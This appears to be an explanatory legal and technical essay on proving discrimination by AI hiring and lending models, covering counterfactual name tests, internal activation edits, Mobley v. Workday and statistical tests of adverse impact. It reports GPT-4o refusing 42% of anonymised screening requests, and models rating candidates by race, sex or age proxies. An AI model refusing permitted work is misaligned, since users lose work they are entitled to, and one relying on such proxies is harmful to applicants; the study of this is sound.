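One difference is the number of files. Arcuschin and colleagues used 1,336 résumés, while Vohra and Ravikiran put 40 names on each of 12 basic profiles in each field. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the candidate is close to the borderline. In the invented loan test, the decision changed for 14% of the files. If borderline cases are equally common among the 12 profiles, we would expect one or two, and there could easily be none. Thousands of requests measure the effect on those 12 profiles very precisely, but they don't show what would happen with others.

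The signals differ too. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names. Arcuschin and colleagues also changed pronouns and affiliations, and in the loan test they stated the applicant's religion explicitly. A stronger signal is more likely to have an effect, but also more likely to convey something besides the trait. Membership of a religious group, for example, might suggest that an applicant has community support.

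The instructions may be the most important difference. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps of less than 2 points in four models when they used simple prompts that warned against bias. When they added details of a real employer, such as Meta's name, location and public description of its culture, the gap in one model rose to 11 points in favour of Black candidates, even though the prompts still included the warnings. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference in the three commercial models they tried this on.

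The effect was also hard to predict. With Meta's details in the prompt, those three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, and returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used short, plain prompts and turned off reasoning where they could. When they turned it on for two models, the small ratings advantage for Black job applicants nearly vanished. They didn't test long prompts about a particular employer, where Karvonen and Marks found the largest gaps.

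A firm that uses one of the newer models therefore can't cite the null result as proof that its system is fair, nor can an applicant use the older results to prove otherwise. Either would need to test the system with the firm's actual instructions, job descriptions and company information, on CVs like those it receives, and repeat the test if the firm changes any of these.

### Telling the model to ignore a trait

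As a precaution, an employer can tell the model not to consider race or sex. This instruction is some evidence of what the employer wanted, which matters under an intent rule, but it is poor evidence of what the model does. Karvonen and Marks used warnings that included a reminder of discrimination law and a detailed statement of fairness principles. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and not to infer sex from it. The advantage for women's names fell somewhat in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash but remained significant, and it grew in Llama 3.3 70B.

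Removing the name worked much better, and eliminated nearly all of the effect in the Japanese study, but GPT-4o unexpectedly refused to answer 42% of the requests with the names removed. The name is also rarely the only clue. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Several models favoured the Howard and Morehouse graduates.

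### Evidence from inside the model

A language model processing a CV turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to a particular idea. To find the pattern for race, Karvonen and Marks ran a model on many short texts about white and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction, and the position of a CV's activations along it indicates whether the model is representing the candidate as Black or white.

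They then altered the model so that this position was the same for everyone. If **v** is the activation, **u** is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups, the altered activation is

**v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Suppose texts about Black people average 3 along the direction and texts about white people average 1. The midpoint is 2, so the edit sets every candidate's value along the direction to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer and for every word.

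The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually to below 1 point. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the four models, but by 3.7 points in the fourth. The share of candidates accepted in settings without bias changed by at most 1.8%.

This kind of evidence can distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use. Finding a direction for race establishes only capacity, but if erasing it changes the decisions, the model was using it. The test with universities is especially useful for the third position. The researchers had found the direction for race using separate texts that weren't about these universities, yet erasing it removed most of the advantage for Howard and Morehouse graduates. This suggests that the models favoured those universities largely because they indicated race, rather than because of their academic standing.

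That is close to the question Prince and Schwarcz wanted to ask about commuting distance, and a counterfactual test alone can't answer it. Changing the university on a CV shows that the university matters, but it changes what the CV suggests about race, prestige and location all at once. The internal edit comes closer to isolating race, but may not do so perfectly. If the texts about Black and white people also differ in what they suggest about class, the direction will contain some information about class, which the edit will also erase. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't prove that race is the only mechanism. They also compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, so their results don't extend to age, disability or other ethnic groups.

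The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Karvonen and Marks could edit the four models whose weights are public, but they could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini only from outside. An applicant's expert would also lack this access, as would an employer that rents its model from a developer.

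## Proving an AI's grounds in court

An expert can test a firm's own system only if the firm hands it over, and few firms will do that without a court order. The plaintiff also has to persuade the court that whatever influenced the model counts as the firm's reason for rejecting her.

Neither problem was serious in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. According to the EEOC's complaint, it had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software immediately rejected one woman. When she reapplied, changing only her date of birth to a later one, the company offered her an interview. Kim and Eisler record that a court approved a $365,000 settlement in September 2023.

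Someone had written the unlawful age limits into the program, so the limits were evidence of intent, and an applicant could expose them by applying twice with different ages. The rule was simple enough for a spreadsheet to apply. A trained model usually contains no such explicit rule for a plaintiff to find.

### The steps of a claim

Suppose an employer has a language model rate CVs, and the model rates a qualified Black applicant lower because of her name. Nobody at the firm wanted this. She files a charge with the EEOC and then sues for disparate treatment.

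Her complaint has to state facts that make discrimination plausible. She doesn't have to prove it yet, but just saying that the software was biased isn't enough. At this point she has her CV, a rejection email and the time it arrived. If she knows which model the firm uses, she can cite published tests of it, though the model may behave differently under the firm's instructions.

If the complaint survives, she can use discovery to ask for the model's version and instructions, her rating, any reasoning the model wrote, and the other applicants' ratings. The firm will then probably ask for summary judgment. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, she makes her prima facie case, and the firm answers that her rating fell below its cutoff. Her expert shows that the same CV gets a higher rating under a name more common among white Americans. This discredits the rating, but it doesn't show that the firm lied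 about relying on it. If the judge applies the "honest belief" rule and asks only what the managers believed, she loses at this stage.

At trial she must show that her race probably made the difference, which is hard to define when a model samples its answers. Suppose it passes her CV in 55% of runs under her own name and 70% under the other name, and the firm ran it once. Her lawyer can argue that she would have had a 70% chance under the other name, so she would probably have passed. The firm's lawyer can reply that she was mainly unlucky. Out of every 100 runs under her own name, 45 reject her. Suppose the name changed but the random draw stayed the same, and every draw that passes her under her own name also passes her under the other. Then 15 of those 45 rejections would become passes, so the chance that she lost the interview because of her race is 15/45, or 33%. Both calculations are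 sound, but only the second holds the random draw fixed, and the words "because of" don't specify which to use.

She could use the easier "motivating factor" route, since the name clearly lowered her chances. But if the firm proves that it would have rejected her anyway, the court can't award her damages or order the firm to hire her. The firm calculates a 67% probability that it would have rejected her anyway, so it would succeed in proving this. Applicants who sue for age discrimination can't use this route, because the Supreme Court held in 2009 that the federal age discrimination statute requires but-for causation.

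### Whose ground counts

All of this assumes that the model's reliance on her name counts as the firm's ground. A court could look instead at the deployer's purpose, using its instructions to the model, the settings it chose and its emails as evidence. If a manager told the model to prefer "digital natives", that instruction would be evidence of a preference based on age. Or the court could look at the developer's design choices, such as training a model to favour some group or deciding to leave in a bias it had discovered. The records of those choices belong to a company the applicant has never dealt with.

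The best argument for counting the model's own reliance compares the model with a recruiter. If a recruiter rejects Black applicants because of their race, the employer is generally liable even if its directors forbade this and knew nothing about it. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), a case about a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. If an employer replaces its recruiter with a model that marks down the same people for the same names, nothing changes for the applicants, so it would be odd if the switch ended the employer's liability. Title VII's phrase "because of such individual's race" doesn't mention anyone's state of mind, and the employer can test the model beforehand much more easily than the applicant can.

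Opponents can answer that the employer in *Staub* was answerable for the motive of a supervisor who wanted the employee dismissed, and with a model there may be no such person. *Feeney* requires more than awareness of a harmful effect, and this firm may not even have been aware of it. Counting the model's reliance as disparate treatment would also be severe, because business necessity is no defence to disparate treatment and, under Title VII, only intentional discrimination can lead to compensatory or punitive damages. A firm whose model had an unknown bias could owe more than a firm that knowingly used an unjustified test with unequal effects.

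In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin accept that current AI programs don't have intentions as people do. They worry that where liability depends on intention, firms could escape it by using AI. So they would hold the people and companies behind a program to objective standards. The law might presume that a firm intended the reasonably foreseeable results of using the program, or it might require reasonable care or impose strict liability. Their main examples are defamation and copyright.

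Presuming intent from foreseeable results would conflict with *Feeney*, so judges could hardly do it without changing what intent means in disparate treatment law. A duty of reasonable care looks more promising. Title VII already uses something like it for harassment by a co-worker, where the employer is liable if it knew or should have known about the harassment and failed to act. Under a similar duty, a firm would be liable for its model's reliance on race if reasonable testing would have revealed it. This would still extend the law, because a co-worker who harasses someone has a motive, unlike a model.

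### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American case on these questions began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and been rejected every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He was also rejected for a job with the same requirements as the work he was already doing for that company as a contractor.

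Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024. According to the blog Law and the Workplace (2024), one gap was that Mobley hadn't alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both. He filed an amended complaint, and Lin ruled on it in July in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024).

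Workday argued that the discrimination statutes didn't cover it because it was only a software vendor, but Lin disagreed. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. It made no difference that software did the work. By contrast, an employer that used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 wouldn't make the spreadsheet's maker its agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had alleged only that it screened candidates, not that it found them.

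At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that the employers could be sued for intentional discrimination only if they knew about the screening. Lin reasoned that nobody would be liable unless the vendor counted as an agent.

The ruling leaves it unclear whether the developer of a general-purpose language model counts as an agent of an employer who uses it. If a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five, the chatbot takes part in the decision in a way that a spreadsheet doesn't. But its developer never agreed to screen applicants for that employer and may not know that the chatbot is doing so. A court that looks only at what the chatbot does might call the developer an agent, while one that looks for delegation between the two companies probably wouldn't.

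Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the tools could plausibly have inferred his race and age from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995. But Mobley argued only that Workday was aware of its tools' unequal effects, and under Ninth Circuit precedent awareness isn't intent. He may ask to restore the claims if discovery reveals that Workday meant to discriminate. The court looked for intent at Workday and didn't consider whether the tools' own reliance on race could take its place. On this approach, treating the vendor as an agent helps when the vendor knows what its tool is doing, but there is still nobody to sue for disparate treatment if neither the vendor nor the employer knows.

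The disparate impact claims in Mobley v. Workday went ahead. Judge Lin likened Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting 100 qualified applicants who shared his traits. That comparison may be enough for a complaint, but it is weak proof. If one model penalized a gap in his work history, it could have rejected him 100 times for that reason alone.

### One policy or many

In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. The obstacle was *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, which requires a class to have a common question whose answer helps decide everyone's claim. The women who sued Wal-Mart had none because they were challenging separate decisions by its managers. But the Supreme Court remarked that a biased test given to every applicant would raise a common question.

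The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, treats Workday's system as that kind of test. Judge Lin called its use to score, sort, rank or screen applicants a "unified policy". Workday objected that employers can switch the AI features off and that the effects might vary by employer. Lin answered that the group included only people whom the AI had assessed, and that a single policy can have a net effect even if it has none at some employers. The applicants didn't each have to prove they were qualified, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considered damages.

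Kim and Eisler rely on this ruling for their claim that an algorithm is a single practice, but it supports that claim less than they suggest. Lin applied a lenient standard, close to the test for whether a complaint is plausible, and expressly left Workday free to show later that its system doesn't work in a unified way. The ruling also concerned a collective action, which people must choose to join, under the age discrimination statute. The race, sex and disability classes that the plaintiffs now seek must meet the stricter *Wal-Mart* rules.

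In July 2025, Lin extended the group to applicants screened by HiredScore, which Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday had reported that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and had warned of "hundreds of millions" of potential plaintiffs. Just over 15,000 people have joined.

Workday then challenged the age claim, pointing out that two federal appeals courts don't let job applicants sue over disparate impact under the age statute. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, as HR Dive reported, and in July refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). In June, Lin also allowed claims under California law, which Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court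 Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday can be directly liable under that law for its own part in the screening because it allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff may also argue that the tools treat medical leave as a proxy for disability.

On November 10, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and reject the wider classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday contends that two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that for most of those who joined, there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

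That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because people join such a case after employers keep turning them down. They would do poorly at both sets of employers even if the AI made things somewhat worse. A fair comparison would include all the applicants, including successful ones. The complaint about evidence of scoring is harder to answer, because a person the AI never assessed has no claim about it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

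Every claim still alive is about disparate impact. The case could end without any court deciding what the software's grounds were.

### Getting hold of the evidence

Workday had tested one of its tools for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains why Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request on May 29, 2026. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the purpose was legal advice, and nobody had given the results to a regulator. Workday didn't lose the privilege by mentioning in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias.

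Maatman and his colleagues, who defend employers, advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers. A company that does this can learn what influences its model without giving the results to a future plaintiff. This encourages testing by reducing the fear that it will create evidence against the company, but it also makes discrimination harder to prove. A company that wants to use its results as a defence, however, will normally have to disclose them.

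Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday stores the data, but under its contracts the customer "owns all right, title and interest" in them, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The contracts let Workday release data under a court order, and in 2025 Lin had thought this would help identify the people to notify. Beeler held that this permission didn't give Workday legal control of the data, because Workday couldn't demand them from its customers. When the plaintiffs then approached employers, some told them to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work together on a solution, Maatman and colleagues report.

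The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports on its own workforce, since Workday hires with the same tools. Beeler thought the reports could show what Workday knew about demographic gaps, but such knowledge wouldn't be enough to prove intent under Lin's 2024 ruling. Workday didn't cause all of the difficulties. In January, Lin remarked that the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to have been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

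Trade secrets are usually a smaller obstacle in American courts than people expect, because a judge can order a company to show its model to the other side's lawyers and experts and forbid them to reveal it to anyone else. The main drawback is that the next plaintiff can't use what they found and must start again. Access is harder when the employer rents a language model, because the plaintiff also needs evidence from the developer, which isn't a party to the case.

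The model may also have changed since it made the decision. Federal rules require employers to keep application records for a year, and longer once someone files a charge, but it is unclear whether "records" include the model's version and its instructions. If a firm loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to the firm, but only if the judge finds that the firm meant to deprive the other side of it. A developer that retires old models on a routine schedule probably doesn't intend to deprive anyone of evidence.

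An applicant looking for a comparator rarely knows who else applied, but the employer's files may contain thousands of scored CVs, and some will resemble hers. Her own CV under another name is a closer match than any real person's. Some judges may object that nobody with that CV ever applied. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a standard to Mobley that accepts either a comparator who fared better or "other circumstances" that suggest discrimination, which leaves room for this kind of counterfactual test.

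The expert then has to defend the design of her test. The firm will ask why she chose those names, those CVs and that version of the model, and whether her instructions matched the firm's. These questions are fair because researchers have seen an apparent racial penalty almost vanish once they compared the same applications. Federal judges must exclude expert opinions that don't rest on reliable methods, so a poor design can end the case before a jury hears it. In *Mobley*, according to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs' evidence has a serious gap on the one claim that 15,000 people have joined.

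### The burden of proof in Europe

European law deals with missing evidence partly by shifting the burden of proof. Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer then has to prove that there was none. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, by contrast, the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff throughout. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the American employer therefore wins, while the European employer loses once the presumption applies.

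In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice applied this idea to an opaque pay system. A Danish employer paid supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and its staff couldn't tell how it calculated them. Women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The Court held that when a pay system is totally lacking in transparency, and figures for a fairly large number of workers show that women earn less, the employer must prove that the system doesn't discriminate.

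An employer whose ranking model nobody can explain looks much like Danfoss if the claimant has figures for the two groups, but rejected applicants usually have none. In *Meister* (2012), a German company twice rejected a woman of Russian origin without an interview, and she asked whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she had no right to be told, but that a judge may treat a complete refusal to give information as one of the facts that raise the presumption of discrimination.

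A court in Bologna, Italy, took a similar approach to an algorithm in 2020. Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts, and made no exception for those on strike. The court found indirect discrimination, and counted it against Deliveroo that the company hadn't explained in concrete terms how the ranking worked.

A claimant may need to show more than that a decision was opaque. In *Efobi v Royal Mail* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman in Britain had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs with his employer. The company produced no evidence from the people who had rejected him. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him because he first had to prove facts that pointed to discrimination, and the tribunal didn't have to infer them from the missing evidence. Mobley got past the complaint stage in California with 100 rejections, but a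 British tribunal could decide that a similar list proves nothing without information about who got the jobs.

When the burden of proof shifts to firms, they have a reason to keep old models and instructions. To show that ethnicity played no part in a rating, a European employer would probably need to test the version of the model it used, with the instructions it gave at the time, so deleting either would hurt its defence. An applicant could also get some of the facts she needs for her initial case from the explanation that EU data protection law already entitles her to.

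### When applicants send their own agents

All these rules assume that somebody can find out who the applicants were. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Private Again* that AI agents acting for customers may prevent this. Such an agent could browse a shop, pay with a single-use card and collect the goods from a locker without revealing whom it represents. The shop couldn't discriminate by race or by proxy because it wouldn't have the information needed to do so.

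If every customer shopped through an anonymous agent, plaintiffs would also be unable to prove discrimination. They would have no identifiable comparator for a disparate treatment claim, and the shop would have no figures by group to support a disparate impact claim. They also couldn't gather the facts for a plausible complaint. Mukherjee and Chang add that wealthier and more technically skilled people will get good agents sooner, so discrimination will be concentrated on everyone else. They suggest providing free or subsidized agents, and ask whether the law should let retailers refuse the agents.

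Mukherjee and Chang's argument is about shopping, and it applies poorly to jobs and loans. They concede that the protection works only if the agent is a "genuine shell" that leaks no clues. An agent applying for a job can't meet that condition, because even if it leaves out the applicant's name, the employer needs to know her education and career to assess her, and eventually meets her. An agent applying for a loan can't meet it either, because a bank must by law identify its customers.

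Partial anonymity is more likely, and it could be worse for applicants than full anonymity or none. Suppose agents remove names and photographs but leave in the universities. A model can still mark down graduates of historically Black colleges, but the employer's records no longer show which applicants were Black, so some of the evidence of discrimination is gone.

If applicants concealed information that reveals their group, this would mainly weaken disparate impact claims, which depend on data about the groups real applicants belong to. An expert can still investigate a model's grounds by sending it invented CVs with different universities, even if real applicants conceal theirs. The plaintiff can also testify to her own race. Direct evidence could survive too, since a manager might write an email about choosing a requirement to keep a group out without knowing which individuals it would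 exclude.

Mukherjee and Chang's argument is stronger for neutral rules. A shop that demands a large deposit from every anonymous agent may shut out far more customers from one group than another, and its records would not show it. They suggest that agent providers keep records that only a judge can open. A court could then work out which customers belonged to which group, if the providers knew their users' race or could ask. Courts could also survey applicants afterwards, though people who were turned down may be more willing to answer.

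## What a gap in outcomes shows

A rejected applicant who claims disparate impact has to show that the employer's practice causes a gap between groups, and most of her evidence will be statistical. She doesn't have to prove what a model based its decision on.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which applicants for laboratory assistant jobs get an interview. The model selects 240 of the 600 applicants in group A, a selection rate of 40%, and 112 of the 400 in group B, a rate of 28%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.70.

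### How large the gap has to be

Under the four-fifths rule in the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The hospital's ratio is below 0.80. But Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) warn in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that machine learning researchers have given the rule far more weight than it has in law. The EEOC itself has called it "merely a rule of thumb" that can be inappropriate.

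One weakness is that the ratio takes no account of how many people applied. A standard significance test does, by dividing the gap by its standard error:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the combined rate, 352/1,000 or 35.2%. The standard error is 3.1 percentage points, so z is 12/3.1, or about 3.9. If the model tended to pass both groups at the same rate, a gap this large would occur about once in 10,000 times. Experts usually call a gap significant when z is at least 1.96, which would happen by chance 5% of the time.

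The two measures can disagree if the hospital has far fewer or far more applicants:

| Applicants (A and B) | Selection rates | Adverse impact ratio | z | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | 40% and 27.5% | 0.69 | 1.3 | 19 points |
| 600 and 400 | 40% and 28% | 0.70 | 3.9 | 6 points |
| 60,000 and 40,000 | 40% and 38% | 0.95 | 6.3 | 0.6 points |

With 100 applicants, the hospital still fails the four-fifths rule, but the gap could easily be due to chance. Even if every applicant had a 40% chance of passing, group B's ratio would fall below 0.80 about one time in five. With 100,000 applicants, the hospital comfortably meets the rule, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap. A significance test can't determine whether a difference of 2 points is large enough to matter.

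When a fixed formula makes the decisions, chance comes from who happened to apply, since the formula would give the same 1,000 people the same results every time. A statistically significant result suggests that the gap would persist with the next 1,000 applicants, but it doesn't show what causes the gap.

Small numbers are a particular problem when auditors check groups defined by several traits, such as older Black women. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that fixed thresholds often flag noise in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. Ferrara proposes that auditors report the smallest gap they could have detected for each group. A firm with only 40 applicants from a group could not then present a statistically insignificant result as proof of equal outcomes.

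The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers passed a hair drug test. The ratio of pass rates was about 0.99, but Black officers failed several times as often as white officers, and over eight years the difference was statistically significant. A federal appeals court held that the Black officers didn't also have to show that the gap was large in practice. Chien and colleagues report that courts generally require both statistical significance and a large gap, so the officers might have lost in another court.

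### When another factor explains the gap

Suppose the hospital's model relies heavily on a professional certificate, which state law doesn't require for the job. Half of group A has the certificate, but only 30% of group B does. The model passes 70% of certified applicants and 10% of the others, whichever group they belong to:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 210 of 300 (70%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
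| Not certified | 30 of 300 (10%) | 28 of 280 (10%) |
| All applicants | 240 of 600 (40%) | 112 of 400 (28%) |

Certification accounts for the whole gap. This is a good answer to a claim that the hospital treats members of group B worse than similar members of group A, but a poor answer to a disparate impact claim, because it identifies the practice the plaintiff needs to challenge. An expert who finds no disparity after adjusting for certification has assumed that certification is a fair criterion, which is what the two sides dispute.

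New York's financial regulator investigated complaints that the Apple Card's lending model discriminated against women. According to Chien and colleagues, the bank could explain every decision people had complained about by factors such as credit score, income and debt, and the regulator's statistical analysis found no unlawful discrimination. Such explanations rebut a claim that the bank treated women worse than men with similar finances. To rebut a claim that one of the factors needlessly excludes women, the bank would also have to justify using that factor.

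The model causes the gap in the sense that the gap would disappear if the model ignored certification and passed everyone at the same rate. But a court that followed the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion might still attribute the gap to an outside cause, the difference in certification, as it might with commuting distance at the call centre.

If a court accepts that the model causes the gap, the hospital has to show that certification is job-related. It needs evidence about how well people do the job, because the pass rates of 70% and 10% reflect only how the model uses the certificate. Suppose 85% of its certified assistants have done the job well, compared with 75% of those without a certificate. Certification would then predict performance somewhat, but a 10-point difference is weak support for passing certified applicants seven times as often. The hospital also can't claim that the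 certificate is indispensable, since its model passed 58 people without one.

The plaintiff can then look for another requirement that would work equally well. Suppose a short practical test measures the same skills, and 330 applicants in group A and 200 in group B would pass it. If the model gave the test the weight it now gives the certificate, the model would pass 258 people in group A (43%) and 160 in group B (40%), for a ratio of 0.93. If people who pass the test do the job as well as certified people, and the test is cheap to run, the hospital would struggle to defend its use of the certificate.

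An overall gap of zero can also be misleading, because a model might favour a group on one input and penalise it on another, so that the effects cancel out. Ferrara proposes removing the influence of legitimate factors from a ranking and then testing whether what remains still correlates with group membership. This is a good way to find unexplained differences, but someone still has to decide which factors are legitimate. At the hospital, the test would find nothing once someone had classed certification as legitimate.

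### Accuracy measured against biased records

The hospital might defend its model by showing that it predicts past performance accurately, but that defence depends on how accurate the performance records are. Suppose the records cover 100 former assistants from each group, and 60 in each group did the job well. Supervisors gave good ratings to all 60 from group A, but to only 40 of the 60 from group B.

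A validation study based on these ratings would give a score of 100% to a biased model that reproduced them perfectly. A model that identified everyone who really did well would score only 90%, because it would disagree with the supervisors about 20 of the 200 people, all of them in group B.

The same error can first make the biased model look job-related. When the plaintiff then proposes the correct model as an alternative, the error also lets the hospital reply that this model is 10 points less accurate. A court that compares only accuracy would find for the hospital at both steps, so courts have to ask first who produced the labels and how.

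A better study would use an outcome that doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion, such as the share of blood samples an assistant labels correctly. But the hospital has such figures only for people it hired. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) discusses this "selective labels" problem. Lenders face it too, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The hospital's model rejected 522 applicants without a certificate. The few such people it has hired may have been unusually strong in other ways, so their record doesn't show how the 522 would have done.

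### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Developers can usually build many models for the same task that predict about equally well, a phenomenon called model multiplicity, and these models make mistakes about different people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a smaller gap need not reduce accuracy, although people often assume it must because they think each task has one best model.

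Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group, of whom 50 could do the job well, and an employer can choose between two models:

| | Capable people passed | Other people passed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group A | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% |
| Model 1, group B | 30 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 30% |
| Model 2, group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% |
| Model 2, group B | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 50% |

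Both models are right about 160 of the 200 applicants, and each wrongly passes 20 people and wrongly rejects 20. But everyone Model 1 wrongly passes is in group A and everyone it wrongly rejects is in group B, which produces a gap of 40 points. Model 2 splits both kinds of mistakes evenly between the groups and has no gap. The employer has no business reason to prefer Model 1, but if its developers looked only at accuracy, they might choose Model 1 without noticing the difference.

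Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory model of equal accuracy almost always exists. They don't promise that it will be much less discriminatory, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to redistribute. But they point out that models used for hiring and lending often make many mistakes.

### When accuracy and equal rates conflict

Accuracy and equal selection rates conflict when the groups differ in the outcome the model predicts. Suppose 300 people (50%) in the hospital's group A would do the job well, but only 120 (30%) in group B. A perfect model would pass exactly those people, so its selection rates would differ by 20 percentage points.

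Passing 80 more people from group B closes that gap with the fewest errors, bringing the group's rate up to 50%. The model is then wrong about 80 of the 1,000 applicants, so it is 92% accurate. If the hospital's actual model is less accurate than that, some other set of decisions would be at least as accurate and have no gap.

Laufer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They measure a model's usefulness as the share of good applicants it passes, minus λ times the share of other applicants it passes, where λ reflects how costly the second kind of mistake is. An equally useful model with no gap exists if the current model's usefulness is no higher than

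U* = 1 − min(n_A/n₊, λn_B/n₋) × (r_A − r_B)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of applicants who would and wouldn't do well, and r_A and r_B are the shares of groups A and B who would do well. For the hospital with λ = 1, this comes to 1 − (400/580) × 0.2, or 0.86. A model that passes 80% of the good applicants and 15% of the others scores only 0.65. The hospital therefore can't argue that the difference between the groups makes its gap mathematically unavoidable.

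The proof shows that such decisions exist, but not that anyone could find a model that makes them. To pass the right 80 people, the hospital would have to know in advance how every applicant would perform. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they also prove that deciding whether any better model exists is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case. But they show that a firm with full information could efficiently get very close to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak excuse.

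### How a search works

Developers already build many versions of a model to find an accurate one, so the simplest way to look for a version with a smaller gap is to record each version's gap as well. They can vary the inputs, the type of model and its settings, or change what it predicts. In an example Black and colleagues give from US tax data, researchers reduced disparities in who would be audited by predicting how much money an audit would recover instead of whether it would find a problem. They needed no new data to do this.

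An even easier way to narrow a gap is to retrain the model. Training usually involves some randomness, so running it again gives a slightly different model. Laufer and colleagues tested how much this helps on 1994 census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. They took up to 100 retrained models at a time, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and measured its gap on another set. The chosen model's gap was 4.5 percentage points below average for one simple type of model and 0.6 to 1.7 points below for the others. The most useful type became slightly more useful, while another became almost 2 points less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

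Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) found more variation in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*. Among 5,000 versions of each model, the spread between the largest and smallest gaps was often about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A developer who starts from a typical model, rather than the one with the largest gap, would gain much less. The researchers also trained on samples of only 3,000 people. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands of records, and models trained on more data tend to vary less.

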